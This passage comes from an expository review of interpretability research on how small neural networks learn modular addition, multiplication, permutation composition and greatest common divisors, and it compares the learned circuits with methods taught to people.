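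A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up like this, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something close to it. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 share exactly the same position. With modulus 67 and the same frequency, they are neighbours, each 1/67 of a turn from the next. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an *approximate coset*. A neuron tuned to this frequency is active for the whole run and most active for the numbers in the middle, so membership of the set is a matter of degree. The network picks the candidate with the highest total score, rather than finding the one number that belongs to every set.

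The theorem also suggested how many circles a network needs. A number *n* has at most about log *n* factors, so the exact method needs few remainders even when the modulus is large. For the approximate method, McCracken and colleagues assume that a network picks *m* frequencies at random and adds up one cosine score for each. They show that the right answer then beats every other candidate by more than *δm*, with a probability of at least *ρ*, if

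*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1)

For an even chance (*ρ* = ½) of a margin of about 0.16*m*, this simplifies to *m* > ln *n*. The network then needs more than 4.1 frequencies for modulus 59, 4.7 for 113 and 8.5 for 4,999. Nanda's main network, with modulus 113, used five. The derivation uses approximations and the numbers depend on *ρ* and *δ*, so the theorem is better evidence for the rate of growth than for any particular count.

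McCracken and colleagues tested how the number of learned frequencies grows with the modulus, using MLPs with moduli up to 4,999 and transformers with moduli up to 4,013. The number closely followed the logarithm of the modulus, for prime and composite moduli and for both kinds of attention. The exception was MLPs with one hidden layer and no trained embedding, which learned every available frequency. Adding a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

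They also replaced neurons with fitted waves and found that networks still answered every sum correctly over a wide range of training settings. In the first layer, a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* was enough to describe each neuron's input. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*, like those in the Clock algorithm.

McCracken and colleagues started with the exact theorem, a standard topic in number theory courses, and expected networks with composite moduli to use it. They were partly right, since networks trained modulo 66 did favour frequencies that gave exact cosets. But networks often learned only one such frequency alongside several others, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the neurons that used it and those that used the others.

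### Discs, circles and doughnuts

Two networks could both fit the approximate theorem even if one added angles and the other took midpoints. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that networks with learned attention also take midpoints.

They grouped neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs to ReLU, with one data point for each of the 3,481 sums. If the network has already added the angles, sums with the same answer should coincide and the points should form a circle. If it has averaged the two numbers' positions, the points should fill a disc. If it has kept the positions separate, the points should form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one direction around it for each number. The paper proves that neurons whose input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* can produce a disc or a torus,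 but not the Clock's circle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of the Pizza circuit and the other of the Clock. Both contained a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance in the group of neurons examined. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and recorded which sum activated each neuron most. The two kinds of transformer gave very similar results, close to those of MLPs that receive the two embeddings added together. MLPs that receive the embeddings side by side clearly differed and formed toruses. The researchers conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

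This is good evidence that the Clock label was too simple, but their measurements still show a difference between the two kinds of transformer. They repeated Zhong's comparison of how networks respond to changes in the two embeddings, using every combination of *a*, *b* and *c* instead of a random hundred. Results for some networks of the two kinds overlapped, so the test does not always tell them apart. The gap between the two distributions was 0.78, which they call a very strong difference on the statistic they used. For distance irrelevance, the gap was only 0.21. They also found that some neurons in networks with learned attention respond directly to *a* + *b*, and they describe attention as a weak source of nonlinearity.

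*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, puts this less starkly. It reports that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), by other researchers, still gives the older description, in which the standard transformer for this task uses the Clock algorithm.

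### What counts as the same algorithm

The Clock and the Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues define them, agree at some levels of description and not at others.

| Level | Clock | Pizza | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of the inputs | Points on several circles | Points on several circles | Yes |
| Intermediate quantity | The point for *a* + *b*, on the circle | The midpoint, usually inside the circle | No |
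| Main operation | Multiplication | Absolute value | No |
| Score on one circle | Depends on *a* + *b* − *c* | Also depends on *a* − *b* | Partly |
| Whole network | Add up the scores and take the highest | Add up the scores and take the highest | Yes |

Zhong and colleagues identify an algorithm by what the network does on each circle. By that standard the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, because they need different operations and make different mistakes when only one circle is left. McCracken and colleagues identify an algorithm by the strategy of the whole network. Their comparison is breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level and is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue. Both groups could accept every row of the table and still disagree about whether it describes one algorithm or two.

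The broader definition risks becoming trivial. McCracken and colleagues place the shared solution at the neuroscientist David Marr's "computational" level of analysis, which they say concerns what problem a system solves. All networks that add correctly are the same at that level. But the approximate theorem is more specific, because it excludes a memorised table and predicts how many frequencies a network will use.

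There may be no general way to decide whether two algorithms are the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". In one of their examples, Euclid's own version of his algorithm subtracts repeatedly, while the usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Most mathematicians would call both Euclid's algorithm, but a child who has not learned to divide can use only the subtraction version. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on why someone is asking.

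Two methods can also be similar without being identical. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a test that compares the internal representations of many variants of two networks. They tried it on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. The four methods that sort the list had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and 0.01 to the two that count. By analogy, the Clock and the Pizza could be distinct methods in the same family.

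A taught method is a sequence of steps, so we need the finer standard to test whether it predicts what a network does. A pupil who turns the hand of a clock follows different steps from one who looks for a midpoint, even if both use a circle.

Whichever standard is chosen, it remains unclear what the learned-attention network computes between its embeddings and its scores. The discs in the published networks suggest that it mostly uses midpoints. But a pure midpoint method would make the scores depend heavily on *a* − *b*, and Zhong and colleagues measured little dependence. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the measured dependence varies with how well a network's frequencies complement one another and how far its neurons depart from the pure midpoint pattern. On that view, many of these networks fall between a Pizza and a Clock.

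### Circles are easier to predict than steps

The looser reading of the clock face, that the numbers lie on some circle, fits these experiments well, although early results seemed to contradict it. In Zhong's main experiments, only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers met the strict criterion for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. Plots of the others showed lines and looping curves. McCracken and colleagues reproduced such plots and found that these shapes appeared when the two axes came from different frequencies, but that the numbers always formed a circle when both axes came from the same one.

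The clock face is a poorer guide to the steps. The Clock algorithm combines two turns into one, as the lesson does, but the Pizza algorithm takes a midpoint. For 10 + 3, that midpoint lies between 12 and 1, close to the centre of the clock, and a pupil would have no reason to use it. On a single 12-hour circle, the Pizza algorithm also fails for 7 + 1, which is easy to solve by turning a clock hand. A prediction from the clock face that networks add turns would have been right for some of Zhong's networks. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are correct, even those networks begin mostly by taking midpoints.

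## Multiplication, permutations and common divisors in small networks

Researchers have trained small networks to multiply, combine shuffles and find common divisors, tasks for which people learn methods other than the clock face. The networks that multiply again use circles, but with the numbers in an order that isn't taught in school. The networks that combine shuffles seem to check where individual objects go, much as people do. The networks that find common divisors use a method nothing like Euclid's algorithm.

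### Multiplication modulo a prime

Pupils first meet multiplication as repeated addition. On a clock with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, 2 × 5 is five jumps of two places, starting at 0 and landing on 2, 4, 6, 1 and 3. Pupils can also work out that 2 × 5 is 10 and take away 7 to get 3.

Early evidence suggested that networks multiply in a less orderly way than they add. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. The addition networks used a few key frequencies, as Nanda's did, but the multiplication networks used every frequency about equally.

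In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Huu Danh Nguyen found a few key frequencies for multiplication too, by reordering the numbers before looking for waves. The order comes from the powers of a single number, called a generator. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every number from 1 to 6 once before the sequence repeats. The *discrete logarithm* of a number is the exponent on 3 that produces it.

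| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, so you can multiply modulo 7 by adding these exponents, or logarithms, modulo 6. For 2 × 5, the logarithms are 2 and 5, which add up to 7, or 1 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 1 is 3, which is also 10 modulo 7. On a circle, the six numbers are 60° apart in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The angles for 2 and 5 are 120° and 300°, and their sum is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 3. Once the numbers are in this order, a network can multiply with the Clock algorithm.

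Nguyen used Nanda's architecture, modulus and share of training pairs, but trained the network on products instead of sums and left out zero. With the numbers in order of their logarithms, the embeddings had four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 of the 512 neurons were tuned to a single frequency. With the numbers in their usual order, the same tests showed no key frequencies and no neurons tuned to a single frequency. The earlier result therefore came from the order in which researchers had looked at the numbers. Nguyen found the same kind of circuit for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. The circuit also appeared in about 80% of the networks trained modulo 113 from different random starting weights.

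The logarithms wrap round at 112, which is not prime, so some of the circles group the numbers into exact cosets of the kind McCracken and colleagues describe. At *k* = 56, each step is half a turn, so the circle has two positions, one for even logarithms and one for odd. At *k* = 8, it has fourteen. Only the circle with *k* = 47 gives every number its own position.

Nguyen also found neurons whose activity rises and falls with the sum of the two logarithms, as the Clock algorithm requires, but did not intervene on the network. An earlier experiment by Furuta and colleagues provides some causal evidence. They took the embedding from a trained network, froze it inside a new one and trained the rest. Embeddings from addition hindered multiplication, and vice versa. But when they instead transferred everything between the embedding and the output weights, addition and multiplication helped each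 other, at least with small training sets. We would expect this if both kinds of network add angles and differ only in where they place the numbers.

Mathematics predicted this circuit better than the metaphor of repeated addition did. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) had already used discrete logarithms to write down weights for a network that multiplies. When they trained networks to multiply modulo 97 and reordered the learned weights by logarithm, they found waves similar to those in the handmade network. Zero has no logarithm, so the handmade network handles it separately.

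The slide rule is one taught method that does work like the network. It marks each number at a distance proportional to its ordinary logarithm, so sliding one scale along the other adds two logarithms and multiplies the numbers. On a circular slide rule, where a full turn stands for a factor of 10, the user multiplies by adding rotations. Someone who had learned to use one could have guessed that the network would turn multiplication into addition, but would have got the order of the numbers wrong, because a slide rule keeps 1, 2 and 3 in sequence and the network does not. It is also easier to choose the slide rule over repeated addition after seeing the circuit.

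### Products without inverses

When the modulus is not prime, multiplication can lose information. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so you can't tell from 12 which number was multiplied by 3. This means 3 has no inverse, and no table of logarithms can cover all the numbers. To find out what networks do in such cases, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11) in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*.

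They propose that the network sorts numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, the class for divisor 3 contains 3, 6, 9 and 12. The product of any two of these numbers is also in the class, and multiplying by 6 leaves each of them unchanged, just as multiplying by 1 does for ordinary numbers. The successive powers of 3 are 3, 9, 12 and 6, so the class has its own circle with four positions, and multiplying two numbers means adding their turns around it.

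Multiplying a number from outside the class by 6 gives its counterpart inside the class. The counterpart of 4 is 24, or 9 modulo 15, so 4 × 3 gives the same result as 9 × 3, which is 27, or 12 modulo 15. The counterpart of 14 is also 9, so 14 × 3 is 12 as well.

The numbers modulo 165 fall into eight classes, ranging from the 80 numbers that have inverses to 0 on its own. In each of the five largest classes, four to eight frequencies accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the embeddings. One attention head's weights depended mainly on the classes of the two numbers, while the other three heads showed the finer waves needed to distinguish members of a class. Chen and colleagues computed scores from the circles in each class and compared them with the network's logits. The scores explained 99% of the variance for one small class, but only 71% for products of two numbers with inverses.

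Chen and colleagues call their evidence only correlational because they have not yet tried ablations or patching. If their interpretation is right, repeated addition is a poor guide to this network. A pupil jumping round a clock with fifteen positions follows the same procedure whether each jump is three places or four, and so has no reason to sort the numbers first.

### Permutations as matrices

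A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Suppose three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row. Swapping the first two and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Most people would follow one cup at a time, so that A goes from first place to second and then to third. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB instead. Rotations around a circle give the same result in either order, so no set of circles like those for addition can represent all the rearrangements.

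Three cups have six permutations, and five objects have 120. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations of five objects. The networks received each permutation as a separate symbol, with no indication of which objects it moves.

Their explanation comes from *representation theory*, the branch of mathematics that uses matrices (square tables of numbers) to describe operations such as permutations. If the three cups stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is either a turn or a flip of the triangle. A 2 × 2 matrix describes each movement, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for one movement followed by the other. A *representation* is a set of such matrices, one for each permutation. For five objects, the smallest representation that gives every permutation a different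 matrix uses 4 × 4 matrices, which move five points in four dimensions.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up a matrix for each input and multiplies the two. It then multiplies the product by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix and adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This sum, called the trace, is highest for the right answer, because its inverse exactly undoes the two permutations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

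The main network used two representations: the set of 4 × 4 matrices and the *sign*, a single number that is +1 for permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The traces of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the activity that matched the 4 × 4 matrix of the product raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. However, this matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the relevant neurons, and most of the rest reflected the two inputs separately. The representations also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

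### Permutations as cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, most neurons detect whether a particular object ends up in a particular place.

Suppose two neurons check whether cup A ends up third. The first permutation moves A to some place *u*, and the second moves the cup in place *v* to third place. A ends up third only if *u* and *v* are the same. In the example above, the first swap puts A in second place and the second swap moves the cup in second place to third, so *u* and *v* are both 2.

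The embedding of the first permutation can supply *u*, and the embedding of the second can supply −*v*. One neuron applies ReLU to *u* − *v* and the other to *v* − *u*, so together they give the size of the difference, which is zero only if A ends up third. Any other value counts against every candidate answer that has A in third place. With five objects there are 25 such checks, which are enough to identify the answer.

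The permutations that put object A third form a coset, comparable to the numbers that share a remainder. Across 128 networks for permutations of five objects and 100 for six, the inputs to most neurons hardly varied within the cosets of some group of permutations. Some neurons use cosets that have no simple description in terms of one object. Every network also had at least two neurons for the sign of the permutation.

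Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only the match between *u* and *v* matters. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, so that each neuron computes the size of the difference on its own, reduced the loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

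The logits can't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict nearly the same scores. For three cups, the trace is always one less than the number of cups the candidate puts in the right place.

| Candidate | Number of candidates | Cups in the right place | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Two cups exchanged | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All three cups misplaced | 2 | 0 | −1 |

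### Attempts to combine the two accounts

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that both groups described real properties of the neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues did not specify which values the neurons use for *u* and *v*, even though some values would give poor results.

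In the triangle picture, the matrices only rearrange the three corners. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron uses a pair of corners and measures how far the two permutations move them along a fixed line. These distances are the values of *u* and *v*, and all the neurons in a circuit must use the same line. With four objects the corners form a tetrahedron, which Wu and colleagues recovered from a network's weights. Their account also explains why networks learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices more often than another of the same size. The first moves five points and needs at least 25 neurons, whereas the second moves ten and needs 100.

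To test an explanation, they used it to write a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The program based on the combined account proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The program based on the coset account alone couldn't prove a minimum accuracy for any of the networks.

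The combined account also failed for roughly half the networks. Many of these used different lines for different pairs of corners, or had no neurons for some pairs. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method as described, and got qualitatively similar results. The interventions are therefore weaker evidence for the coset method than they first appeared.

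In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training a simplified network almost always drives each neuron towards a single representation. This supports the part of the matrix account that is retained in the combined account.

Following each cup in turn is a fairly good guide to what the neurons that track single objects do. Both the person and the network use A's position after the first permutation as an intermediate step. But a person follows A forwards through both permutations, whereas the network works forwards from the start and backwards from the end, then checks whether the resulting positions match. It does this for every object and every position at once. The sign neurons have no counterpart in the human method.

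People are a poorer guide to what happens with longer sequences. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the arrangement after a series of permutations. The models combine neighbouring permutations, then combine the results, so each layer can double the number of permutations covered. Eight permutations then take three rounds instead of the seven steps needed to combine them one at a time. The researchers found no evidence that the models follow the objects through each permutation in turn. Patching supported this, because to change the answer, the researchers had to copy activations from another run across a stretch of the sequence that grew exponentially from layer to layer.

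Some of the models also computed the sign of the final arrangement first, which rules out half of the possible answers. This varied between training runs, though Li and colleagues could influence it with an intermediate training task. Someone watching a shell game would be unlikely to use either method, because you can't yet locate the ball by combining two moves from the middle of the sequence.

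### Greatest common divisors

*Opening the AI black box* (2024), a paper on turning trained networks into programs, illustrates Euclid's algorithm with 55 and 45. Dividing 55 by 45 leaves 10, dividing 45 by 10 leaves 5, and dividing 10 by 5 leaves no remainder, so the greatest common divisor is 5. The method works for any two whole numbers, however you write them.

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers, most with four layers, on pairs of numbers up to a million. Unlike the networks described so far, these received the numbers as digits, so Charton could vary the base. People usually write numbers in base 10, while computers use base 2. The networks' performance depended heavily on the base.

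| Base | Primes dividing the base | Accuracy on random pairs | Divisors from 1 to 100 predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 |

The accuracies in the third column are less impressive than they look, because about 61% of random pairs have no common divisor above 1, and a network that always answers 1 would get those right. In base 31, the trained network does hardly any better. Network size made almost no difference. In base 30, a one-layer network with fewer than 300,000 weights reached 93.3%, and a 24-layer network with 714 million reached 93.4%. In base 31, every size scored 61%.

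Charton found that three rules describe nearly all the answers:

1. The network gives the same answer for all pairs with the same greatest common divisor.
2. The answers it gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10, these are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and their products with 5 and 25, up to 100.
3. For any other pair, it gives the largest of these numbers that divides the true answer.

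In base 10, the network therefore answers 5 for a pair whose greatest common divisor is 15, and 1 for a pair whose greatest common divisor is 7. The rules meet Brown and VanLehn's standard for pupils' bugs because they predict which pairs the network will get wrong and what it will answer instead.

The pattern of errors rules out Euclid's algorithm, which would find a common divisor of 7 as easily as one of 5 and would not depend on the base. The algorithm would also be hard to implement in these networks. For numbers below a million it can take 28 divisions, each needing the remainder from the one before, and most of the networks had only four layers.

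Charton suggests that the network looks at the last digits. In base 10, a number that ends in 0 or 5 is divisible by 5, and the last two digits determine whether it is divisible by 4. The final 5s in 55 and 45 are enough to identify 5 as a common divisor. In a prime base such as 31, the last digits determine only divisibility by 31 and its powers. Charton inferred this from the network's answers without examining its weights, so the internal steps remain a hypothesis.

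Schools teach these tests, such as recognising multiples of 2 and 5 by their last digit. The network resembles a pupil who finds common divisors by splitting numbers into primes but can test for only a few primes. Someone who predicted this method instead of Euclid's algorithm would have been partly right, and could have worked out from the number base which primes the network would learn first.

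### Changing the training examples

Networks with large bases eventually also learned other primes. One network, in base 1000, made no visible progress for about 100 epochs, then learned within five epochs to recognise a common divisor of 3, along with multiples such as 6 and 15. Charton calls the method a sieve because each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs into multiples and non-multiples.

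The choice of training pairs had a larger effect. When Charton drew numbers evenly from 1 to a million, 90% of them were above 100,000, so the network almost never saw a pair such as 6 and 9. Charton contrasts this with teaching, which starts with small examples. In a second set of experiments, one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones throughout training. The number of divisors the network predicted correctly rose from 13 to 48 in base 10 and from 2 to 44 in base 31. Making large common divisors more frequent as well raised this number to between 87 and 91 for all bases above 1000. The networks still followed the three rules, with the newly learned primes added.

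When Charton made all common divisors from 1 to 100 equally frequent in training, the rules no longer held. A network using base 10 still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for each group changed from one epoch to the next. For pairs with no common factor of 2 or 5, it answered 1 at epoch 266, mostly 19 at epoch 267 and 73 at epoch 268. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%. The reliable answers in the earlier experiments therefore depended on how often each divisor appeared in training, because the network gave each group its most common answer, which in those experiments was also the smallest.

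## Theory: deriving the learned solution from the task

Researchers can also try to predict a circuit from the task, without considering how people teach it. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) asks why trained networks do modular addition with something like a clock, when counting up or subtracting the modulus would also work. If the answer also applied to other tasks, it would be an alternative to teaching as a source of predictions.

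### Weights worked out by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve modular addition without any training. His network has one layer of neurons between input and output. Each neuron adds a weight for *a* to a weight for *b* and squares the total. For every candidate answer *c*, it then multiplies this square by a weight for *c* and adds the result to that candidate's score. All three weights are waves at the neuron's own frequency *k*. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p* as before, they are cos(*wa* + α), cos(*wb* + β) and cos(*wc* + γ), where the phases α, β and γ shift the waves sideways.

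Squaring provides the multiplication that the Clock algorithm needs, because the square of a sum contains twice the product of its two parts:

2 cos(*wa* + α) cos(*wb* + β) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + α + β) + cos(*w*(*a* − *b*) + α − β)

Multiplying the first term on the right by the output weight gives two waves, one of which is ½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) + α + β − γ). Gromov sets γ = α + β, so the phases cancel and this wave becomes ½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is half the Clock algorithm's score.

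The full calculation also produces eight unwanted waves, each of which still contains some combination of α and β. If many neurons share a frequency and have random phases, these waves largely cancel, while the useful wave adds up because it is the same for every neuron. The solution is therefore approximate and improves as the network gets wider.

Gromov also trained networks of this kind on about half of the table modulo 97. Plain gradient descent, without weight decay, produced similar waves, and α + β − γ was close to zero for most neurons. The trained networks needed fewer neurons than the handmade one to reach perfect accuracy, because training can find phases that cancel better than random ones. With more neurons, the handmade weights also work with ReLU in place of squaring, but Gromov shows this only experimentally. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* extends the construction to longer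 sums, and networks trained to add four numbers modulo 11 learned qualitatively similar weights.

Gromov's construction proves that a network can solve the task using waves. It does not explain why training produces this solution, since the same kind of network could also memorise the table.

### The margin argument

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues explain the preference for waves by the size of the weights. Their argument uses the *margin*, which for a single sum is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score. A network's margin is the smallest such difference over the dataset. It is about 2.4 for the five equal circles modulo 113 in the earlier example.

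Larger weights alone can increase a network's margin. In Gromov's network, doubling every weight multiplies every score by eight. Morwani and colleagues therefore compare the margins of networks whose weights have the same total size, and call a margin measured this way the normalised margin.

Training lowers the loss by raising the right answer's score above the others. It can do this by making the weights larger or by arranging them better, but regularisation penalises larger weights. Wei and colleagues proved that as the penalty on weights shrinks towards zero, the normalised margin of the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest possible value. Their theorem does not guarantee that training will find this network.

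To find the best arrangement, Morwani and colleagues first compare the right answer's score with the average wrong score over the whole table. Each frequency in a neuron contributes to this difference in proportion to the product of three strengths, which measure how much of that frequency is in the weights for *a*, *b* and *c*. The limit on the size of the weights applies to the sum of the squared strengths, which we can suppose is at most 1. If the neuron uses one frequency, each strength can be 0.58, and their product is 0.19. If it divides that sum equally between two frequencies, each strength is 0.41 and each product is 0.07, which makes about 0.14 in total. A neuron therefore does best with a single frequency.

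Different neurons can still have different frequencies. The largest margin requires all the wrong answers to tie, because a wrong answer with an above-average score would reduce the margin. In the earlier modulo 7 example, the wrong answers tied only when all three frequencies contributed.

The theorem applies to networks that have one hidden layer of squaring neurons and fit the complete addition table for a prime modulus *p*. If such a network has at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin, every neuron uses a single frequency, its phases satisfy Gromov's condition, and every frequency appears in the network. A memorising solution that Morwani and colleagues constructed has a smaller margin.

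The proof measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the neurons' norms instead of the usual squares. Networks trained with a penalty of this kind approached the predicted margin, and each neuron's weights were almost purely of one frequency. With ReLU and the standard penalty, which the proof does not cover, one frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the power in a neuron's input weights.

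The prediction that every frequency appears is less reliable. Nanda's main transformer used only five of the 56 available frequencies. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar theorem for permutations of up to five objects, in which every representation except the trivial one appears, but the main network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed used only two. Wei's theorem also does not explain Gromov's networks, which learned waves without any penalty on their weights.

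### How a frequency takes over a neuron

The margin argument describes where training should end, whereas He and colleagues, in their study of modular addition, follow the weights during training. Their proofs assume one hidden layer, squaring neurons, the complete table and very small starting weights. Both numbers share the same input weights, so each frequency in a neuron has one input phase φ and one output phase ψ, and Gromov's condition becomes ψ = 2φ. If *A* and *B* are the frequency's input and output strengths and *D* = 2φ − ψ is its misalignment, then early in training

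rate of change of *A* ≈ 2*pAB* cos *D*

rate of change of *B* ≈ *pA*² cos *D*

The misalignment also shrinks towards zero, and shrinks faster as the strengths grow. A well-aligned frequency therefore grows quickly, which improves its alignment further, so a small initial lead decides the outcome. The frequencies do not affect one another at this stage. He and colleagues compare the process to a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting strength and misalignment. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with equal strength, the one with the smallest initial misalignment very probably wins.

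In their later paper on finite groups, He and colleagues prove that when the starting weights are uniformly random, each frequency is equally likely to win, so *k* = 1, the order on an everyday clock, has no advantage.

Squaring makes the proofs manageable, but networks that use it often train unstably, so He and colleagues ran most of their experiments with ReLU. They prove only a partial result for ReLU, that a neuron that starts with one frequency gains small amounts of its multiples. They also replaced ReLU with other functions after training. The network still answered every sum correctly with the absolute value or the square, but got about 4% right with *x* or *x*³, which is what guessing gives modulo 23. The network evidently depends on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which the Pizza algorithm also uses.

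Their three-stage account of grokking is also based on experiment. They trained a network on 75% of the table. In the memorisation stage, the network first learned pairs that appeared in both orders, such as 5 + 9 and 9 + 5. Its accuracy on the remaining training pairs fell to zero before it memorised those too.

The theory also predicts which wrong answers score highest. Suppose a squaring network uses every frequency equally and its phases are evenly spread. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer, 14, then scores 10.5 in suitable units, 10 and 18 each score 4.75, and every other candidate scores −1. The network gives 10 and 18 higher scores because squaring also combines each number with itself, producing 2 × 5 and 2 × 9. Someone who misread a clock face would be more likely to answer 13 or 15, which are next to 14.

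### A prediction for a different task

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that He's analysis starts by breaking the weights down into waves, which assumes that waves matter. They derive the waves from the training data instead. For each value of *a*, they record which answer goes with each value of *b*. In modular addition this record is a shift, so if *a* is 3, every *b* moves three places round. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every shift and change only in phase. Early in training, each wave in a neuron's weights therefore grows or shrinks independently of the others.

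This method also gives predictions for tasks unrelated to clocks. XOR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so 5 XOR 3 compares 101 with 011 and gives 110, or 6. For XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the method gives patterns of +1 and −1, known as the Hadamard basis, instead of waves. Each pattern records whether a number has an even or odd count of 1s in a particular subset of its six binary digits. Wang and colleagues predicted that each neuron would specialise in a single pattern, and when they trained a network, most of the neurons that grew did.

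A person doing XOR on paper compares one column at a time, which corresponds to only six of the 63 non-constant patterns. A prediction based on this method would therefore have included far fewer features than the theory allows.

XOR is a better test of the theory than modular addition, because the theorists who studied modular addition already knew which circuit they had to explain. Gromov cites an early post by Nanda and Tom Lieberum that described the circuit, and Morwani and colleagues set out to explain its published form.

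Wang and colleagues also predict which activation functions will work. The interaction between *a* and *b* depends on the function having a squared term near zero. Tanh has no such term, and networks that used it generalised poorly, while networks that squared their inputs did well. ReLU also worked, although this part of the analysis does not cover it because it has a corner at zero.

The equations are approximations meant to describe only part of training. In a small test modulo 7, about half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency. The simplified equations predicted the right frequency for 93% of these neurons, compared with about a third for guessing among the three frequencies. Unlike He's proofs, the analysis allows for missing sums and wrong labels, which it treats as noise. The main experiments used 80% of the table.

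### Longer sums

The theory also has consequences for the order of steps when a network combines more than two inputs. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that receive a sequence of numbers or permutations and output the combined result. Its proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, polynomial activations and starting weights close to zero, trained on every possible sequence. Such a network learns one frequency or representation at a time, assuming that each neuron keeps its frequency once it starts to grow.

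The order of learning depends on how the researchers encode the inputs. For modular addition, the network first learns the frequency that is strongest in the encoding. If neighbouring numbers had similar encodings, that would often be *k* = 1, so the network should start by arranging the numbers as they are on an everyday clock. This supports the view that the jumbled order of the numbers in Nanda's network came from presenting them as unrelated symbols.

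Networks with one hidden layer have to combine all the numbers at once, so they need many more neurons as the list gets longer. The construction in the paper uses 30 neurons to add two numbers modulo 11, 200 to add four and 28,160 to add ten. Marchetti and colleagues show that other architectures can avoid this growth. A recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another, can add each number to a running total. A deeper network can combine neighbouring pairs, as the language models studied by Li and colleagues did with permutations.

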